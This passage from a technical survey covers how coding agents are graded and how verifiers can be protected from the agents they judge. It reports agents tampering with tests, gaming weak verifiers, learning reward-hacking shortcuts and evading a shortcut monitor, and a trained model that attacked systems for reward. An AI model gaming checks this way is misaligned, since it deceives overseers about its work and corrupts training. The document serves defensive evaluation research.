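| Kimi K2.5 | 34.1 | 21.7 |

The runs with and without tools differed in more than the validator. A model without tools received every file in its prompt and only had to write an answer, while a model with tools had to find the files and save its solution through shell commands. With tools, 39 percent of Kimi's runs crashed. Gemini recovered to 47.6 percent when Yubeaton and colleagues gave it a stricter sequence of steps to follow. Adding two more checking tools then made almost no difference.

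The type of check seems to matter more than the number of checks. With the stricter steps, Gemini ran a simulation in 64 percent of its correct attempts and 41 percent of its wrong ones, but it compiled about equally often in both. Compiling confirms only the form of a circuit. Simulation could also be linked to correct attempts because agents reach that step more often on easy tasks.

### Errors that an agent can act on

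*SeqFeed* (Du, Niu and colleagues, 2026) kept the simulator and the tests the same and changed what agents could learn from a failure. On 256 circuit designs, some agents received only the simulator's error messages, while others could also look up any signal's value at a chosen moment and trace which parts of the circuit had produced it. The added tools raised the share of designs that passed in all six model settings, by 8.7 to 18.3 percentage points, with the largest gain from 53.0 to 71.3 percent. As in Jouini's study, the tests that provided feedback also decided the score.

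One of their examples is a circuit that should add up the numbers it accepts. Given 5 and 10, it produced 20 instead of 15, an error that could have many causes. The agent checked the running total just before the circuit added the 10 and found that it was already 10, not 5. It then traced the total back to the condition that updates it. The circuit was adding a number whenever one was offered, even if it had not yet accepted it, so it had counted the 5 twice.

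Knowing exactly where an error is may not help an agent that doesn't know how to fix it. Terraform reports that a setting is "not expected here" but does not name the right one, and invented settings made up 27 of Qwen's 69 remaining failures. In DSL-Bench, error feedback alone raised correctness by 3.8 points on five languages. Looking up documentation or examples first, then using them with the feedback to make repairs, raised it by 16.3 points.

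### References, hidden rules and versions

Most of GPT-4o's policy failures after the retries were false rejections. Eleven of the 14 failures disappeared when Jouini showed the model the text of the policies. Many of these policies required a particular internal name, such as "example", that the request did not mention.

In hardware, false rejections can come from timing. A specification may let a circuit take several clock cycles to answer, but a validator that compares it with a reference cycle by cycle will reject any design whose delay differs from the reference's. *BEHAVE* (Wu, Gokmen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by matching each output to the input that caused it, whenever the output arrives. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna produced more correct designs at a lower cost when it was given this comparison tool in place of the tests it would have written itself. This is cleaner evidence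 than the Terraform result, because the designs were judged against a reference that the agent never saw.

However, the tool is only partly independent of the agent. It chooses the test inputs and compares the outputs, but the agent writes both the circuit and the model of correct behaviour used in the comparison. If the agent misreads the task, both can contain the same mistake, as can happen when agents write their own tests. The LAMMPS parser does not have this weakness, because its grammar was written before the agent began, but it checks much less.

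A validator also needs to match the version of the language. Zhou and colleagues found that models asked for SysML v2, a language for describing engineered systems, often wrote fragments of version 1. A validator built for the wrong version could accept these fragments and reject correct version 2 code. *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (2026) describes a Terraform system that uses a fixed version of each cloud provider's rules. It stores a copy of those rules with the verdict, the logs and the identifier of each policy it applied, so that an auditor can repeat the check. The LAMMPS tool lets the user specify a version, but its parser does not yet fully support the differences between versions.

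## Protecting the check from the agent it judges

Even if a validator's rules are good, its result can't be trusted if the agent can alter it. Agents have sometimes passed a check by changing or exploiting something it depended on. A sandbox protects the host computer from the agent, but it often doesn't protect the tests, which may also be inside the sandbox.

*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) applies privilege separation, a computer security principle that gives each part of a system only the access it needs. For grading, this means the agent must not be able to write to the tests, the programs that run them or the report they produce.

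This is hard to achieve because most tests have to run the agent's code. Even after the agent has stopped, the code it wrote is active during grading. Take a test from the shop:

```
assert discount_percent(100) == 10
```

This line runs the function and checks the result in the same program as the agent's code. SplitBench, a framework by Houlamy and colleagues, separates the two jobs. One environment calls the function with 100 and returns a number. A trusted program outside that environment, called the Oracle, stores the expected value, 10, and checks the number against it.

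### From the agent's files to a verdict

For the shop, SplitBench would work like this:

1. The agent works in its own environment and can run any tests it likes there, but none of them count towards the verdict.
2. When the agent has stopped, SplitBench collects the changed files from the folders meant for its work. The task's settings can exclude test files and compiled programs.
3. SplitBench copies the collected files onto a fresh copy of the original project.
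4. The Oracle sends the test inputs, such as totals of 99, 100 and 101 euros, without the expected results. A small program called the adapter calls the function with each one.
5. The adapter returns the results, here 0, 10 and 10.
6. SplitBench checks the size and format of this reply, so that a malformed one cannot disrupt the grading.
7. The Oracle compares the results with the expected ones and decides whether the attempt passes.

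SplitBench assumes that the agent's code may control the whole test environment, including the adapter. The Oracle checks only the returned values, so a message that all tests passed has no effect. The grading code can be public as long as the expected answers and the random seed that generates some of the inputs stay secret.

Each test, or group of tests that the original benchmark runs together, gets a fresh environment without network access. If the adapter crashes or runs out of time, the attempt fails, since the agent's code could have caused the problem. If the container software breaks down, the attempt gets no verdict.

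### Where existing frameworks draw the line

Houlamy and colleagues compared SplitBench with several frameworks that also run the agent's code to grade it.

| Framework | Where the tests run | What decides the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect AI | Usually the sandbox the agent worked in | A scorer outside the sandbox |
| SWE-bench | A fresh container with the agent's patch | The log that the tests print |
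| METR Task Standard | The agent's container | Scoring code there, under a separate user account |
| Harbor, as Terminal-Bench 2.0 uses it | The agent's container | Tests in that container |
| Harbor, as DeepSWE v1.1 uses it | A separate container with the agent's patch | Tests in that container |
| SplitBench | A fresh environment for each case | The Oracle, outside that environment |

They conclude that only SplitBench rules out false test reports and interference between tests by design. A fresh container, as in SWE-bench, removes whatever the agent left running, but the verdict still depends on a log written while the agent's code was running. A stronger sandbox would not change this, because the benchmark itself gives that code access to the log.

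In October 2026, Harbor added a tool that runs submitted code under a restricted user account. The expected answers stay in the same container, protected by file permissions. Each task's author decides whether to use the tool.

### What the separation cost and prevented

Houlamy and colleagues converted two existing benchmarks to SplitBench: Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line jobs, and DeepSWE v1.1, a set of feature requests for software projects. For each task, one Claude Opus 5.5 agent rewrote the grading and another reviewed it. They converted 180 of the 202 tasks at a median cost of about $10 each. The reviewer asked for changes to 173 of the 180 conversions and found a security problem in 67.

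When SplitBench and the original graders judged the same files, they agreed in 98.7 percent of 1,374 comparisons. In five of the 18 disagreements, the original grader counted crashed tests as passed. In twelve others, the agent had changed or added test files, which the original grader ran and SplitBench ignored. The comparison leaves out seven attempts that SplitBench did not grade because two conversions wrongly banned a type of file link. Counting all seven as disagreements would lower agreement to 98.2 percent.

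The converting agents also wrote 429 submissions designed to tamper with the grading. The original graders accepted 230 of them and SplitBench accepted none. SplitBench's result is limited evidence that it resists tampering, because the researchers included a conversion only after it had rejected every such submission written for it.

In a later test that provides better evidence, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to pass each task without solving it, and could read the grading code but not the expected answers. SplitBench rejected 126 of the 168 attempts that ran to the end, or 75 percent. Of the 42 that passed, 33 did so because the original tests were too weak, and none did so because of a flaw in SplitBench itself. In the shop, moving the verdict to an Oracle would not expose the `+ 1` in `invoices.py` if no test produced an invoice.

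In three more cases, the code returned acceptable values without containing the feature the task asked for. The Oracle cannot detect this because it checks only the values, so a person or a monitor would have to read the code. Because the researchers had told the attacking model not to attack the container or the host machine, the 75 percent measures how well the grading withstood attack, not how secure the isolation underneath it was.

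SplitBench cannot grade tasks whose result is a running service or that set a speed target. In 87 of the 112 DeepSWE conversions, it still relies on the original test program's report for regression tests, which check that existing features work. Rewriting thousands of these tests would have taken a lot of work. The Oracle checks the requested feature's values, so a false report alone cannot make the task pass, but it could hide damage to an older feature.

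### Scoring a run that did not finish

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) presents a benchmark of 69 tasks. Each task has 5 to 15 steps, and each step builds on code the agent wrote in earlier steps. Because that code could be hostile, the graders rebuild the program from its source files and run it under an account that can neither read the expected outputs nor write the score. They also stop the agent's processes before computing the score.

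A step scores zero if the build fails, if any group of tests runs fewer cases than it should, or if grading takes too long. A grader that only counted failures would find none in a run where no test started, and it would also accept "6 passed, 0 failed" when the shop has seven tests.

This rule wrongly rejects work by scoring it zero when a test cannot run because the sandbox lacks a database, as with the refund test earlier. SplitBench's separate outcome for infrastructure failures avoids some of these errors, but a grader can use it only when it can rule out the agent's code as the cause.

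When a task involves upgrading software, the graders check the running system instead of reading its configuration files. For example, they start a web application and query which version of Rails, its web framework, is running. The configuration file specifies which version should run, but the application might be using another one or might not start.

The graders also test that programs fail when they should. The tests for a Lua interpreter include programs that must stop with an error, so an interpreter that runs every program to the end does not pass.

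### Why false passes do more harm in training

When a developer uses an agent, a false pass lets one bad patch through. In reinforcement learning, a false pass also earns a reward, so the model learns to produce more false passes.

Training can make a rare shortcut common if the shortcut passes the tests. Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 2 percent of its attempts. The shortcut always passes, while honest work passes 40 percent of the time. If each round of training makes the model repeat the two approaches in proportion to their successes, the odds of a shortcut grow by a factor of 1 / 0.4, or 2.5, per round. After five rounds, the model takes the shortcut in 67 percent of its attempts. Real training is more complicated, and honest work would normally improve too.

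False rejections make the problem worse. If overly strict tests reject half the correct solutions, honest work passes only 20 percent of the time and the factor rises to 5. After five rounds, 98 percent of attempts are shortcuts.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team that develops the Qwen models, describes protections against both errors. To reduce wrong rewards, an agent inspects each training task and discards those with unclear instructions or with tests that do not match the instructions. Faulty tasks were much more common among those the model never solved, so repeated failure may reflect a problem with the task more than with the model. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two benchmarks and left a third about the same.

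The team also added a monitor that reads the record of each training run and reduces the reward when the model relied on a shortcut. The table shows averages over three versions of SWE-bench.

| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, no shortcut detected | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests, shortcut detected | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

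Judged by the total alone, the monitor seems to have made the model worse. The table shows an improvement, but some of it could be shortcuts that the monitor doesn't recognise, because the monitor also supplied the table's verdicts and the model had learned to avoid triggering it. To limit this, an agent reviews recent runs after each stage of training, and the team adds any new shortcuts to the monitor's list. The paper argues that developers have to keep updating the check because no fixed check stays reliable as a model improves.

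Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that training tasks that allow cheating, or that a model can pass only by cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month in spring 2026 and flagged problems, including broken tasks and exploitable rewards, in more than 10 percent of the environments in use.

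To see what happens without such checks, Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a model on 80 environments known to be exploitable (*Training a misaligned reward seeker*). In simulations, the model attacked other computer systems to get a better score, which it had never done before this training. It appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader, so ordinary safety tests could miss the change. Because the experiment used only flawed environments, it does not show how much harm a few of them would do in a normal training mixture.

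### Repairing weak verifiers

Developers already have large collections of training tasks, many with weak verifiers. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that models could pass 22 percent of 1,860 command-line tasks without doing the work. They then built a system that repairs verifiers automatically.

The system first moves the verifier into its own sandbox, which receives only the files the verifier needs to do its job. One agent then looks for ways to pass without doing the task, and another repairs the verifier whenever the first finds one. The search starts again after each repair. Both agents can use a cheaper model than the ones the verifier will later judge, because the searching agent can read the verifier's code.

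A repair that blocks cheating may also block honest work, so each repair has to pass three tests. A reviewer checks that it has not changed what the task requires. The repaired verifier must accept a stored set of correct solutions. Finally, an agent that has seen neither the verifier nor a solution must be able to solve the task from the original instructions.

In one case, a repaired verifier accepted all 11 stored solutions, but the fresh agent's correct solution failed because it needed a file that the verifier no longer received. The system rejected the repair, and the next version included the file.

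The table shows how often Claude Opus 5 passed 102 Terminal-Bench tasks after GPT-5.6 Luna had repaired them.

| Verifier | Honest attempts that passed | Cheating that passed, verifier unseen | Cheating that passed, verifier visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Moved to its own sandbox | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| Moved and repaired | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |
| Moved and repaired, without the three tests | 71.2% | 7.5% | 57.5% |

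The verifiers stopped slightly more cheating without the three tests, but they rejected far more honest work. With the tests, honest attempts passed almost as often as before. But the researchers chose tasks that Luna could solve and that had known solutions, so the verifiers might reject more honest work on harder tasks with unusual solutions.

An agent that could read the repaired verifier still cheated successfully in 63 percent of its attempts. The verifier still decides the result in the same environment where the agent's code runs, whereas SplitBench separates the two. The two studies used different tasks and attacking models, so comparing their percentages does not show how much this separation matters. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues also have not trained a model with the repaired verifiers to see whether it cheats less.

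### Working tests and a separate acceptance check

An agent needs detailed feedback to repair its work, but if the feedback reveals the final check, the agent can fit its code to that check. Benchmarks hide their tests to prevent this.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) compared ways of limiting agents' access to the tests. When agents could not see the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but they also solved fewer ordinary tasks. When they could read the tests but not change them, their performance on ordinary tasks recovered, but some cheating remained.

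The usual compromise is to give the agent tests it can run while it works and keep a separate acceptance check for the end. In many *Multi-step SWE* tasks, the agent can run sample tests as often as it likes, while the grader uses hidden cases based on the same specification. Hidden cases help most where there are few sample tests. In a task to build a page-layout engine, the sample tests included two on floats, which are elements that text flows around, and the hidden tests included 22. One agent passed every sample test but calculated the size of floats incorrectly.

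*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far scores on the two kinds of test can diverge. Agents built 30 programs, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The working tests covered features separately, and the hidden tests combined them. Agents passed nearly all the working tests, but Claude Code scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests. The largest gaps grew by about 27 points with each tenfold increase in program size, and giving agents more attempts did not reliably close them.

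The paper calls this gap reward hacking, but an honest agent that never tried its features together would produce the same gap. In either case, the shop's owner needs an acceptance check that combines the features. If the working tests cover discounts and refunds separately, the acceptance check should test buying two items with a discount and returning one.

The main drawback of a hidden check is false rejections, because the agent gets no error messages revealing unstated requirements. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, two language models looked for such requirements and flagged 23 percent of tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35 percent in SWE-bench Pro. The 30 best agents on Verified solved an average of 31 percent of the flagged tasks and 88 percent of the others.

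False rejections can be much rarer when the check targets a specific known fault. In *SWE-Duel* (2026), agents repaired bugs that other agents had planted. Researchers reviewed 50 repairs that failed only the hidden bug test and found that three were legitimate, 45 had missed the bug, and two were unclear.

A developer can look for false rejections by running the acceptance check on several different correct solutions. *VerifierBench* (2026) describes a generated verifier that passed its own tests but rejected all four correct solutions because they changed a file it did not allow them to change. Another verifier for the same task accepted all four, and both verifiers rejected all ten wrong solutions. In these tests, the file restriction therefore caused false rejections without catching any additional wrong solutions.

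Correct solutions also help developers make a check stricter. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) kept a new test only if it rejected a known wrong patch but accepted the developers' fix and every other passing patch not known to be wrong. These tests removed 264 of 484 false passes. Most of the tasks it could not improve had no other acceptable patch to try the new tests on.

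When the check and the agent disagree, people tend to blame the agent. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) found 28 faults in its own verifiers, 24 of which rejected correct work, and its researchers had first blamed the model in all but one case. They recommend inspecting the check whenever several separately written solutions give the same answer and it differs from the expected one. Such agreement isn't enough to overrule the check, because models can share a misunderstanding.

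Someone also has to decide what to tell the agent after a rejection. If the shop's owner pastes the failed acceptance test into the next prompt, the agent can fix the fault quickly, but the owner then needs a new acceptance test because the agent has seen the old one. The owner can instead say only that "the invoice and the checkout disagree for some totals", which tells the agent what to repair without revealing the test inputs.
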